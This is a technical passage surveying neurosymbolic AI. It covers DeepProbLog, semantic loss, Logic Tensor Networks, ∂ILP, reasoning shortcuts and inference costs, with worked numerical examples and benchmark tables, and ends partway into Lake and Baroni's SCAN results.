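Also in 1994, Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke showed how to build a network that works out the consequences of a logic program. It has an input unit and an output unit for every statement, and a hidden unit for every rule. The hidden units compute "and", and the output units compute "or". One pass through the network derives whatever follows in a single step, and feeding the outputs back in derives the next step. In the burglar alarm program, if a burglary happens and Mary can hear the alarm, the first pass yields these two facts, the second adds that the alarm rings, and the third adds that Mary calls. A fourth pass changes nothing, so the computation is finished.

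For programs without negation, the network always settles on exactly the statements that follow from the program. With negation it may never settle, because a rule such as `p :- not p` switches p on and off forever. Hölldobler and Kalinke's guarantee therefore covers only programs that avoid such loops.

Their units had thresholds, which gradient descent can't train. In 1999, Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha replaced them with smooth units, so the network could both learn from examples, like KBANN, and carry out deductions. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) still recommend a similar combination of learning by gradient descent and efficient propositional reasoning inside the network.

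These networks are all propositional, so McCarthy's objection applies to them. The grandparent rule, for example, needs a separate hidden unit for every grounding. Later researchers approximated first-order programs with networks, but Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepProbLog* that these methods often excluded recursion and handled neither probabilities nor images.

### Logic in the loss function

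A simpler method leaves the network as it is and changes what training rewards. Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats each output of the network as the probability that some statement is true. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the statements together satisfy a formula α:

L = −ln Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pⱼ)

The sum runs over all truth assignments that satisfy α. For each assignment, the first product covers the true statements and the second covers the false ones.

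Suppose a network has three outputs, for "cat", "dog" and "horse", and the formula requires exactly one to be true. If the outputs are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the three permitted assignments have these probabilities:

- only cat: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504
- only dog: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only horse: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014

They add up to 0.572, so the loss is −ln 0.572 ≈ 0.56. It falls to 0 when one output is 1 and the others are 0. Calculating it doesn't require the right answer, so unlabelled photographs can also contribute to training.

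Xu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with labels for only 100 images. Adding the rule that each image shows exactly one digit raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%, even though the rule contains no information about the shapes of digits. The rule probably helped because it penalizes uncertain predictions, so training moves the boundaries between digits into regions with few images.

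In a harder test, the network had to find the shortest path across a small grid. Semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a path at all from 7% to 70%, and the share of completely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. The other 30% of outputs still broke the rule that they must form a path, because training can leave some violations in place if that lowers the loss elsewhere. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish encouraging a network to comply from enforcing compliance, which takes a separate component that checks, repairs or rejects outputs. Semantic probabilistic layers, a later design that Rader and Russo describe, build the rule into the network's last layer so that every prediction satisfies it.

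### Degrees of truth

Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and d'Avila Garcez proposed in 2016, use fuzzy logic instead of probability. They represent each object as a list of numbers, such as the features of a photograph. Each predicate is a small network that takes such lists and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Connectives and quantifiers are arithmetic operations, so a set of first-order formulas also has a degree of truth. Training adjusts the weights to raise it.

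The choice of operations strongly affects training. Here are three common versions of "and" for two statements that are true to degrees a = 0.4 and b = 0.3:

| "a and b" | Value | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, a + b − 1) (Łukasiewicz) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| min(a, b) (Gödel) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| a × b (product) | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With the Łukasiewicz version, both slopes are zero when a and b sum to less than 1, so gradient descent can't improve two doubtful statements. With the minimum, it can correct only the weaker one. The product gives both statements a nonzero slope, but the slopes shrink as the formula gets longer. If ten statements are each true to degree 0.5, the slope for each is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. Taking logarithms avoids this. A 2022 paper on Logic Tensor Networks recommends the product, with adjustments that keep values slightly away from 0 and 1, where some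 slopes become zero or infinite.

"For all" would be too strict if it took the minimum, since a single exception would decide the result. Logic Tensor Networks use a kind of average,

1 − (mean of (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p),

in which a larger p makes exceptions count for more. If a rule is fully true of three people and true to degree 0.2 of a fourth, its overall truth is 0.8 with p = 1 and 0.6 with p = 2. As p grows, it approaches 0.2.

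Implications can also mislead the learner. One version gives "if a, then b" the value 1 − a + ab. If the network rates someone 0.9 for smoking and 0.2 for cancer, the rule "smokers get cancer" has the value 0.28. The slope is 0.9 with respect to b and −0.8 with respect to a, so training raises the estimate for cancer but lowers the one for smoking almost as fast. Without labels that show who smokes, the network can satisfy the rule by no longer recognizing smokers.

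### Fuzzy or probabilistic?

A value of 0.5 means different things in these two designs. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) uses the rule that a researcher is happy only with a coffee or a publication. Suppose "happy" has the value 1, and "coffee" and "publication" have 0.5 each. In Łukasiewicz logic, "or" adds the two values to get 1, so the rule is completely true. If the values are probabilities of independent events, the researcher has neither a coffee nor a publication with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the rule holds with probability 0.75.

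When an image classifier outputs 0.5 for "cup", the number usually represents uncertainty about whether a cup is present, so probability suits it better than degrees of truth. Probability also gives logically equivalent formulas the same value. If "and" instead multiplies degrees of truth, a statement A that is true to degree 0.5 makes "A and A" true only to degree 0.25, although the two are equivalent.

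The main advantage of fuzzy logic is that it requires less computation. Evaluating a fuzzy formula takes one calculation per connective, while computing an exact probability may require weighted model counting over an enormous number of truth assignments. Semantic loss also requires this counting, so its developers first compile formulas into circuits.

### DeepProbLog and the sum of two digits

Manhaeve, Dumančić and their co-authors in Leuven, Cardiff and Ghent built DeepProbLog by making only one change to ProbLog. They allowed a neural network, instead of a person, to supply the probability of an uncertain fact. A predicate that gets its probabilities this way is called a neural predicate.

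The standard demonstration is a task in which the program sees two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The training data contain pairs of images and their sums, but no labels for individual digits. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, need only two lines, which look like this with more descriptive names:

```
nn(classifier, [Image], Digit, [0,...,9]) :: shows(Image, Digit).
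sum(Image1, Image2, Total) :-
    shows(Image1, A), shows(Image2, B), Total is A + B.
```

The first line makes `shows` a neural predicate. The network `classifier` takes an image and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The second rule, split here over two lines, defines addition.

Suppose the sum is 1. DeepProbLog grounds the program for this query and keeps only the digits 0 and 1, since no larger digit can be part of the sum. Say the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.2 of being 1, and the second image 0.3 and 0.7. The sum is 1 if the images show 0 and 1, or 1 and 0:

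P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

The loss is −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.48. Training lowers it by changing the weights θ inside the network, and the chain rule connects the two:

dL/dθ = (dL/dP) × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ)(∂pᵢ/∂θ).

The logic program computes ∂P/∂pᵢ, the effect of each digit probability on the answer. For the first image, the effect is 0.7 for the digit 0 and 0.3 for the digit 1, because these are the probabilities that the second image shows the matching digit. Backpropagation gives ∂pᵢ/∂θ as usual.

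Given that the sum is 1, the first image is 0 with probability 0.56/0.62 ≈ 0.90, up from 0.8. The classifier gives each digit a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the current probability minus the revised one, which for 0 is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. Gradient descent therefore raises the score for 0, as it would if the image were labelled 0 with probability 0.90. It raises the second image's score for 1 in the same way.

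An untrained network can start from the unambiguous sums, because only two zeros make 0 and only two nines make 18. Once it recognizes zeros, it can learn what a 1 looks like from pairs that add up to 1, and so on.

With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog gave the correct sum for 97.2% of test pairs, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary convolutional network that also had to learn addition from the images. With 3,000 pairs, the figures were 92.2% and 78.3%. The knowledge of addition therefore helped most when data were scarce. After training on single digits, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers with a small change to the program, although its accuracy fell somewhat because one misread digit makes the whole sum wrong. The ordinary network could not handle longer inputs.

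How well the network learns the digits depends on how much the labels reveal. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests this with labels that give only the remainder when the sum is divided by some number k. With k = 9, DeepProbLog, trained on 25,600 examples, identified 89.5% of individual digits, close to the most one can expect, since these remainders can't distinguish 0 from 9. With k = 2, it identified 9.2%, no better than guessing. DeepProbLog also took about ten times as long to train as the other systems.

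Manhaeve and his co-authors also used DeepProbLog to complete unfinished programs. In one task, they wrote a sorting program but left a network to decide when to swap two neighbouring numbers. The network learned this from examples of sorted lists. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 perfectly. Differentiable Forth, an earlier system for the same task, did equally well after training on lists of two or three, but its accuracy fell to 21% after training on lists of four. DeepProbLog's developers called this "program induction", but a NeurIPS reviewer objected in a published review that training neural predicates within a template is not the same thing. The reviewer was right, because people had written everything in the sorting program except one yes-or-no decision.

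### Learning the rules by gradient descent

∂ILP, the system that invented `pred1` in the grandparent task, learns the rules themselves. The user supplies a template that limits the form of the rules, and the system generates every candidate that fits it. It gives each candidate a weight, converts the weights into probabilities, and applies all the candidates at once. If one candidate entails that Alice is Dave's grandparent and another doesn't, and their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the conclusion gets a value of 0.6. Because Alice and Dave are a positive example, gradient descent raises the first candidate's weight. The system repeats the deduction for a fixed number of steps, so it can also learn recursive rules.

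This method tolerates mislabelled examples, which only raise the loss a little, but it can get stuck at an inferior solution. Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette, who developed ∂ILP, ran it many times from different random weights. ∂ILP found the grandparent rules in 96.5% of runs, but a definition of "divisible by three" in only 10%.

It also takes a lot of memory, because the system has to store the groundings of every candidate rule. In a town of 1,000 people, a rule with three variables has a billion groundings. ∂ILP defines each predicate by a pair of rules and gives every possible pair its own weight, so 1,000 candidates for each rule produce a million weights. To keep this manageable, Evans and Grefenstette allowed at most two conditions per rule and two arguments per predicate. Popper avoids this problem by considering one program at a time, but it has no gradient to guide its search.

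Neural theorem provers, which Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel introduced in 2017, make Prolog's search differentiable. Prolog can match `grandpa` only with `grandpa`, but a neural theorem prover represents each symbol as a list of numbers and can match any two symbols, with a higher score the closer their lists are. If `grandpa` and `grandfather` are 0.2 apart, they match with a score of e⁻⁰·² ≈ 0.82. A proof gets the score of its weakest match, and a query gets the score of its best proof. Training adjusts the numbers so that true statements get high scores.

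To learn rules, the prover starts with templates such as `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y)`, in which the three predicates are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning. After training, the user replaces each list with the nearest known predicate and gets a readable rule.

The drawback is that every condition matches every fact to some extent, whereas in Prolog most branches of the search end quickly because the symbols differ. A rule with two conditions therefore has 12 × 12 = 144 possible proofs from the twelve parent facts, and 100 million from 10,000 facts. Training has to keep the intermediate results of all these proofs in memory. Later versions consider only the closest matches, which saves memory but may discard a proof that training would have improved.

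### Letting the logic guess the labels

Abductive learning connects a network to logic without calculating gradients through the logic. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to an explanation, as when a driver whose car won't start concludes that the battery is flat. Wang-Zhou Dai, Zhi-Hua Zhou and colleagues developed the method, which uses abduction to correct the network's guesses.

In the addition task, suppose the sum is 8 and the network reads the two images as 3 and 6. These add up to 9, so at least one is wrong. Changing only one digit leaves two explanations, 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. If the network assigns a high probability to 5 for the second image and a low probability to 2 for the first, the system chooses 3 and 5. The network then trains on these labels as if a person had supplied them, and the cycle repeats.

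DeepProbLog would instead weigh all nine pairs of digits that add up to 8. Choosing a single explanation takes less computation but risks training the network on a wrong label, especially early on, when its predictions are poor. Rader and Russo also describe MetaAbd, a 2021 extension by Dai and Muggleton that doesn't need the complete rules in advance. It learns rules while training the network, including recursive rules and invented predicates, but it can't learn prohibitions.

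Abductive learning is one of several reasons Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that the symbolic part of such a system must be differentiable. Gradient descent needs a slope for the network's outputs, but this slope doesn't have to come from inside the reasoning procedure. In the sum 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, the logic determines only which products to include, so any program that can check whether two digits add up to 1 would do, even if its inner workings are hidden. The sum still has a slope for each probability. A recent algorithm, DPNL, works this way, and its search skips combinations once it is clear whether they can succeed.

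Another system, EM-NeSy, uses expectation maximization. It uses a reasoning program to compute the revised probabilities, such as the 0.90 in the digit example, and trains the network on them as labels. With exact reasoning, this gives the same slopes as DeepProbLog. A third technique is for reasoning programs that can only return a single best answer. It runs the program twice, the second time with slightly altered inputs, and estimates a slope from the difference between the answers.

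### Comparing the frameworks

Choosing between these systems is difficult because their developers rarely test them under the same conditions. Delvecchio and colleagues found that researchers often design artificial tasks to suit the features of their own new method. *Benchmarking in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) also cites the variety of systems and benchmarks as an obstacle to fair comparison.

Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, implemented the same four small tasks in three general-purpose systems. Besides DeepProbLog, they used Scallop and DomiKnowS. Scallop is similar to DeepProbLog but uses Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog, and can save time by keeping only the most probable proofs. DomiKnowS expresses knowledge as constraints on a graph of concepts, which an optimization program can then enforce. The figures are training time per example and memory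 for the whole of training:

| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 5.8 ms, 740 MB | 6.5 ms, 581 MB | 37.7 ms, 574 MB |
| Recognize people and where they work | 20.7 ms, 3,767 MB | 1.5 ms, 297 MB | 14.9 ms, 577 MB |
| Recognize properties of lists of numbers | 5.5 ms, 1,588 MB | 0.9 ms, 345 MB | 77.5 ms, 1,039 MB |
| Find a red shape above a blue circle | 755 ms, 1,346 MB | 13.2 ms, 768 MB | 81.0 ms, 1,413 MB |

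DeepProbLog is slightly faster than Scallop on digit addition, the task most often used to demonstrate DeepProbLog, but 57 times slower on the question about shapes. The shape program has to consider every pair of objects in the image, and several pairs may satisfy the rule, so calculating the exact probability takes much more work. Comparing the two systems on digit addition alone would be misleading. The study measures only time and memory, so it doesn't show whether Scallop sacrifices accuracy for speed.

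Sinha and colleagues also compared how easy the systems are to use. DeepProbLog's users have to write their own code to turn raw data into queries. DomiKnowS automates more of this work and can train each concept on its own labels, when available, instead of relying only on the final answer. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new language designed around learning, because languages such as Prolog and Datalog restrict which methods a system can support.

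### A common definition

De Smet and De Raedt look for what the existing systems already share. They define a neurosymbolic model as a logical language with a semantics, together with a belief function that assigns a weight to each interpretation, meaning each way of giving the symbols values. Drawing a conclusion from the model then means calculating

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) b(φ, ω) dm(ω).

Here φ is a formula and ω an interpretation. The logic function l selects the interpretations that matter, the belief function b (usually a neural network) weights them, and the integral adds up the results. The measure m determines how to add them. If there are finitely many interpretations, the integral is an ordinary sum.

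In the digit example, φ is "the sum is 1" and each interpretation is a pair of digits. The function l is 1 for the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 0 for all others. The function b gives those two pairs 0.56 and 0.06, so the result is 0.62. Without the neural network, the same definition covers probabilistic logic programs and other statistical relational models. For Logic Tensor Networks, b puts all its weight on the one interpretation that the network produces, so the integral reduces to the formula's degree of truth in that interpretation.

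De Smet and De Raedt's table fits 26 systems into this scheme, including semantic loss, DeepProbLog, ∂ILP and neural theorem provers. It shows how they differ, because each system corresponds to a particular choice of language, semantics, l and b. But the scheme is general partly because the value of any function at a single point can be written as an integral with all the weight on that point. The fact that Logic Tensor Networks fit the scheme therefore shows little about what they have in common with DeepProbLog. The definition also admits Neural Logic Machines, whose "semantics" is itself a neural network, and De Smet and De Raedt acknowledge that this leaves open what makes a system symbolic. Finding the single most probable interpretation, which is close to what abductive learning does, requires extending the scheme to take a maximum.

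The definition covers inference and deliberately places no restrictions on learning, so it only partly meets the demand for a combined theory. It describes in one formula how logic and a network's beliefs produce an answer, but it doesn't determine how many examples the network needs or how hard it is to find good weights. Its most immediate use may be in software. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates many neurosymbolic languages into the same kind of arithmetic circuit and runs them in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library. This would let researchers change the logic while keeping the network and the data the same.

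## 2019 to 2026: Wrong meanings and high costs in combined systems

Suppose a network labels three images of handwritten digits, and training requires only that the first two labels add up to the third. Labelling every image 0 meets this requirement, since 0 + 0 = 0. Marra and colleagues use this example, a weaker version of the DeepProbLog task (where the correct sum is given), to show that a neurosymbolic system can satisfy its rules without learning what the symbols in them mean. More images wouldn't help, because the loss is already at its minimum.

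Such a solution is called a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the system satisfies its rules or gives correct answers while its symbols have unintended meanings. Researchers had come across shortcuts in early work on DeepProbLog, but *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed analysis. Its main example is a car that has to stop for red lights and pedestrians. The training data record only whether the car should stop. If the network also switches on `red_light` for pedestrians, the car still stops whenever it should, so even data containing every combination of lights and pedestrians would not expose the error.

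The error matters once someone reuses the concepts. Suppose an ambulance uses the same network with a new rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency. If the network labels a pedestrian as a red light during an emergency, the ambulance drives on. Formal verification doesn't catch the mistake, because a proof that the vehicle stops whenever `pedestrian` is true doesn't cover the case where a pedestrian steps into the road and the network leaves `pedestrian` false.

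### When training must find the intended meanings

Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, α(g) the combination that the network assigns to it, and β(c) the answer that the rules give for a combination c. A deterministic shortcut is any α that the network can learn, other than the one that leaves every g unchanged, for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

This definition makes it possible to count shortcuts. With only the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian", three of the four combinations mean "stop". The network can map each of these three to any of the three without changing the answer, so there are 3³ = 27 maps, 26 of which are shortcuts. In general, each group of M combinations with the same answer multiplies the number of maps by Mᴹ. For the sum of two digits, a network that processes both images together has more than 10⁷⁸ maps that always give the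 right sum.

A different network design can remove all of these shortcuts. If one network reads each image separately, it assigns a single label m(d) to each digit d. For a pair of equal digits, the labels must satisfy m(d) + m(d) = 2d, so m(d) = d. Marconato and colleagues trained models on every combination of digits until they fitted the data almost perfectly. When the network read both images together, 96.7% of DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of those with semantic loss and all Logic Tensor Networks had learned a shortcut. None of the models learned one when the network read the images separately. Reading images separately works for digits because each has its own image, whereas a traffic light and a pedestrian can appear in the same photograph.

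Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of the subject, give a general condition. If a task has no deterministic shortcuts, then every model that fits the data as well as possible has learned the intended concepts, provided that:

- the input affects the answer only through the concepts;
- each input has one definite combination of concepts;
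- each combination has one definite answer;
- splitting probability between two combinations with different answers leaves the system less sure of its answer.

The last condition holds for DeepProbLog. If it gives the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) a probability of ½ each, no sum has a probability above ½. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible fit, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. But a program can use model counting to count the shortcuts before training starts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the question as a constraint satisfaction problem and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its example, swapping the labels 1 and 2 breaks none of the addition constraints.

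### Concept scores beside task scores

Accuracy on the task can hide a complete failure to learn the concepts. Marconato and colleagues measured both with F1 scores, which fall when a system misses cases or reports false ones. A perfect score is 100:

| Task | System | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, 16 of 100 pairs in training | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Same | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
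| Same | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Choosing a driving action | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

In the addition task, eight of the training pairs contained only even digits and eight only odd ones. A network can therefore swap the labels of even and odd digits and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 are both 12. The network read each image separately, but that design isn't enough to prevent such swaps when many digit combinations are missing from the data.

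The driving task uses real road scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Shortcuts don't account for all the errors in its concept score, because some concepts are hard to recognize and some labels are poor. Even a network trained directly on concept labels scored only 60.3. Training on the actions alone still gave a score 21 points lower.

### Concept labels, extra tasks and fuller rules

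Labelling every concept in every combination would leave only the intended map. In the driving task, adding concept labels to DeepProbLog's training raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, but the action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Neurosymbolic systems were also supposed to avoid the kind of work involved in labelling 21 concepts in each scene.

Fewer labels may help little. In the even-and-odd task, concept labels alone left DeepProbLog at 0.1 and Logic Tensor Networks at 0.2. Adding a loss term that encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often raised these scores to 88.0 and 98.6, though the third system, semantic loss, reached only 41.5. Requiring the network to reconstruct each image from its concepts should stop two digits from sharing a label, but it doesn't stop them from swapping labels. Reconstruction alone left all three systems at 0.1 or below.

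Training on several tasks at once worked much better. With three pairs of digits as data, all three systems had a concept score of 0.0 after learning to add, and between 37.6 and 78.1 after learning to multiply. When they learned both together, they scored 98.3 or more. A sum of 5 could come from 0 and 5, 1 and 4, or 2 and 3, but only 2 and 3 also have a product of 6. For this to work, the second task has to rule out wrong meanings that the first allows. Training the car on the ambulance's rule as well would do this, because pedestrians and red lights then require different actions in an emergency.

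Rules about how things change over time can have a similar effect. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognize objects such as walls, doors and lava in two grid games. Training used the complete rules of each game and a few labels for each episode, such as whether the player reached the goal, but no labels for the objects. One rule is that if the player tries to move right and stays in the same place, there is a wall on the right.

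The network could have satisfied this rule by never detecting a player, so Andreoni and colleagues stopped training from adjusting the "if" part of such rules. The network then identified the objects almost perfectly, even with only 50 training episodes. When they changed one game so that a door opened and closed at every step, they replaced the rules and kept the network. The system solved 94.9% of the new puzzles, while a purely neural one, which didn't receive the new rules, solved 7.2%. The network's concepts transferred because they had the right meanings. But these games are deterministic and fully visible, and Andreoni and colleagues warn that less complete rules may bring shortcuts back.

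### Foundation models as a source of concepts

A model pretrained on captioned images already connects the word "pedestrian" with pictures of pedestrians, so it could supply concepts without anyone labelling the driving scenes. Marra and colleagues describe one such design, the label-free concept bottleneck model, which uses a pretrained model to associate a network's internal values with named concepts. This design can distinguish pedestrians from red lights because the concepts no longer depend only on whether the car should have stopped. But the system also inherits the pretrained model's mistakes, and finding them requires some labelled images.

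Language models can also write the rules. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave them plain-English descriptions of 18 tasks and a list of symbols with their meanings, and asked for logical formulas. Because people supplied the symbols, the study doesn't test whether language models can supply concepts. The paper leaves that question to later work and cites evidence that widely used open models can have trouble identifying symbols in data.

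They scored each formula by comparing the truth assignments it allows with those that an expert's formula allows. Suppose the correct rule is "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car goes", which allows seven of the eight assignments. The formula "if the light is green, the car goes" allows only six of those seven, so its F1 score is 12/13, or about 0.92. That score is high, but a system that enforces the formula can never predict that a car will wait at a green light when the road is blocked. A formula that is too permissive usually does less harm, since training can still make the wrong outputs improbable.

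The best model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.786, and the worst, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 0.040. With the best prompt and output format, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, while two smaller models produced usable formulas for 12 and 11. On average, systems trained with the usable formulas had F1 scores within 0.03 of those trained with the experts' formulas. One clear exception was a formula that allowed only 2% of the valid assignments and lowered the score by 0.11. Bortolotti and colleagues tested only models with open weights, so stronger models may well do better. But even perfect rules don't prevent shortcuts. The rule that a car must stop for pedestrians and red lights is correct, but it allows the network to confuse the two because both require the car to stop.

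### The independence assumption

Shortcuts also affect how certain a system is. If the data can't separate pedestrians from red lights, a sensible system would say that there is one or the other and give each a probability of ½. Many systems can't represent this belief, because they treat the concepts in an image as independent. If r is the probability of a red light and q that of a pedestrian, the car should stop with probability

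1 − (1 − r)(1 − q).

With r = q = ½, this is only ¾, because two independent concepts are both absent a quarter of the time. The loss falls to zero only if r or q is 1. Training therefore pushes the system towards assigning probability 1 to a particular concept when the data support only "one or the other". Marconato and colleagues showed more generally that the versions of DeepProbLog and semantic loss they analysed can't express every mixture of shortcuts that fits the data.

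The independence assumption does no harm when each image clearly shows its concepts and the network has learned the intended ones. All the probabilities should then be 0 or 1, so treating them as independent loses no information.

Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a modelling choice and that neurosymbolic systems don't require it. Markov logic and its neural extensions allow concepts to depend on each other directly. DeepProbLog starts from independent uncertain facts, but its rules can give several concepts a shared cause:

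```
0.5::light.
red_light  :- light.
pedestrian :- not light.
```

This program gives each concept a probability of ½, which a neural network could supply, and still makes the car stop with certainty. The reply is therefore right about what the languages can express, though Marra and colleagues accept that the criticism holds for models with independent predictions.

Removing the assumption completely would also take a lot of computation, because an unrestricted distribution over 21 yes-or-no concepts has 2²¹ − 1, or about 2.1 million, adjustable probabilities for each image. Someone therefore has to choose which dependencies to include. Another option, which takes less computation and is also covered in the survey by Marconato and colleagues, is to train several networks and combine their predictions. If one network reports a red light where another reports a pedestrian, their disagreement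 shows that neither concept is reliable.

### How the cost grows

To train on a sum exactly, DeepProbLog has to account for every pair of numbers that could produce it. Each such pair is an explanation of the sum. A sum made entirely of nines has the most:

| Digits in each number | Sum | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 99 | 100 |
| 4 | 9,999 | 10,000 |
| 15 | fifteen nines | 10¹⁵ |

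At a million explanations per second, a single example with 15-digit numbers would take about 32 years.

Column addition avoids listing every combination of digits that gives the known sum. In each column, the known digit of the sum and the carry from the previous column leave ten possible pairs of digits. The first column has no incoming carry, and each later column has two possible carries, 0 or 1, so 15 columns require at most 10 + 14 × 20 = 290 cases. A compiled circuit can save work in a similar way, but weighted model counting is still #P-hard in general, and for some formulas the circuit grows exponentially.

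### Faster circuits, approximations and lazy search

KLay, introduced in 2025, speeds up already compiled circuits. It arranges their operations in layers so that a GPU can run many of them at once. In the addition example, a GPU could multiply the probabilities for every digit pair in all 15 columns at the same time, leaving only the carries to compute one column at a time. KLay doesn't remove the work of building a circuit or shrink one that is too large.

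A-NeSI (2023) replaces exact inference with a neural network that learns to predict its result. The symbolic program generates the training data. For addition, it can draw digits from many sets of probabilities and work out their sums, and the network learns how likely each sum is for a given set. Later queries need only a pass through the network. But the network may not follow the laws of probability. If two independent events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, both occur with probability 0.14. Marra and colleagues point out that keeping a network's output between 0 and 1 doesn't ensure that it calculates this value.

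Another approach is sampling, but random guesses almost never work for long sums, because two random 15-digit numbers have at most one chance in 10¹⁵ of giving the right total. A method called EXAL instead samples explanations, which are all consistent with the answer. For addition, it could choose the first number and subtract it from the sum to get the second. It then weights the samples to construct a training objective. Another method, IndeCateR, reduces the random variation in the slopes that sampling produces, without biasing them.

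EM-NeSy trains the network on revised probabilities from any reasoning program, which can compute them exactly or approximately. Approximation reduces the computation needed for training, but it may lead to different weights, and the guarantees may no longer apply.

DPNL, published in October 2026, uses lazy search, which can rule out many combinations without checking each one. Suppose two two-digit numbers add up to 150. If the first number starts with 3, the total can be at most 39 + 99 = 138, so the search can discard all 1,000 of these combinations. An approximate version can stop early and still give guaranteed limits on the answer's probability. If it has found explanations with a total probability of 0.60 and ruled out combinations with a total probability of 0.35, the true probability must lie between 0.60 and 0.65. The time saved depends on how early the search can rule out combinations.

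Marra and colleagues explain what each of these methods gives up but report no timings or accuracy scores, so we can't tell from their account which is best. None of the methods removes errors in perception. A classifier that reads 99% of digits correctly will read all 30 digits of two 15-digit numbers correctly only about 74% of the time, even if the addition is exact.

Marra and colleagues reject the general claim that neurosymbolic systems can't scale. Their best evidence comes from protein design, where training with the pseudo-likelihood can handle samples of several thousand interacting amino acids. Approximation can therefore make large problems manageable when it suits their structure, but exact inference, on which many of the guarantees depend, may still require too much computation.

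### Did the promised benefits appear?

*Is neuro-symbolic AI meeting its promises in natural language processing?*, a review by Hamilton and colleagues, covers 59 studies. The reviewers recorded whether each study reported success on five goals: reasoning, coping with data unlike the training data, interpretability, learning from little data, and transfer to new subjects. They conclude that "we are not there yet". Only one study met all five goals, and transfer was the goal met least often.

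Studies that applied rules or logic explicitly met 38% of their possible goals (51 of 135), compared with 29% (53 of 180) for studies that left the reasoning inside a network's numbers. The abstract's claim that systems that compile logic into a network or its loss function satisfy the most goals is true only of the total. These systems met 29.5% of their possible goals, compared with 40% for systems in which a network and a separate reasoner correct each other, and 45% for four systems in which a symbolic program calls on networks for certain decisions.

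These percentages are weak evidence about how well the systems work. They are based on what authors reported, and a study that never pursued a goal counts as not meeting it. Nearly every study used its own dataset, so Hamilton and colleagues couldn't compare performance, and more than 80% did not provide source code or details of the computing environment. The review also dates from the time of GPT-3, before most of the inference methods that need less computation were developed.

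Marra and colleagues wrote about four years later and drew on discussions at a French workshop in October 2026. Their account is a fairly cautious statement by people who build these systems, not a systematic review. They call it a "research hypothesis" that explicit rules could let smaller models learn from less data. On unfamiliar data, they cite encouraging results in structured tasks, such as adding numbers longer than those in training, and ask for tests of when the benefit appears. They consider a system interpretable by design only if its reasoning is limited in complexity and its symbols mean what people think they mean. Even then, the explanation covers the reasoning but not how the network arrived at the symbols.

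Safety is the most convincing case for combined systems. A shield, a separate program that checks each proposed action, can block forbidden actions both during training and in use. But its guarantee depends on the network's output. A shield that stops the ambulance whenever `pedestrian` is true would let it drive on if a pedestrian were present but the network detected only a red light.

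## 2018 to 2026: Whether neural networks learn logical rules from data alone

A shield works only if someone writes its rules and the network's symbols match them. Neither would be necessary if a network could learn to reason from examples alone, but early tests of modern networks were discouraging. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about "John loves Mary" with a small artificial language called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP.

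Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and were the standard networks for translation before transformers replaced them. The networks had to produce the actions themselves, without code or a solver. These are the best average scores in each test:

| Test commands | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
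| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
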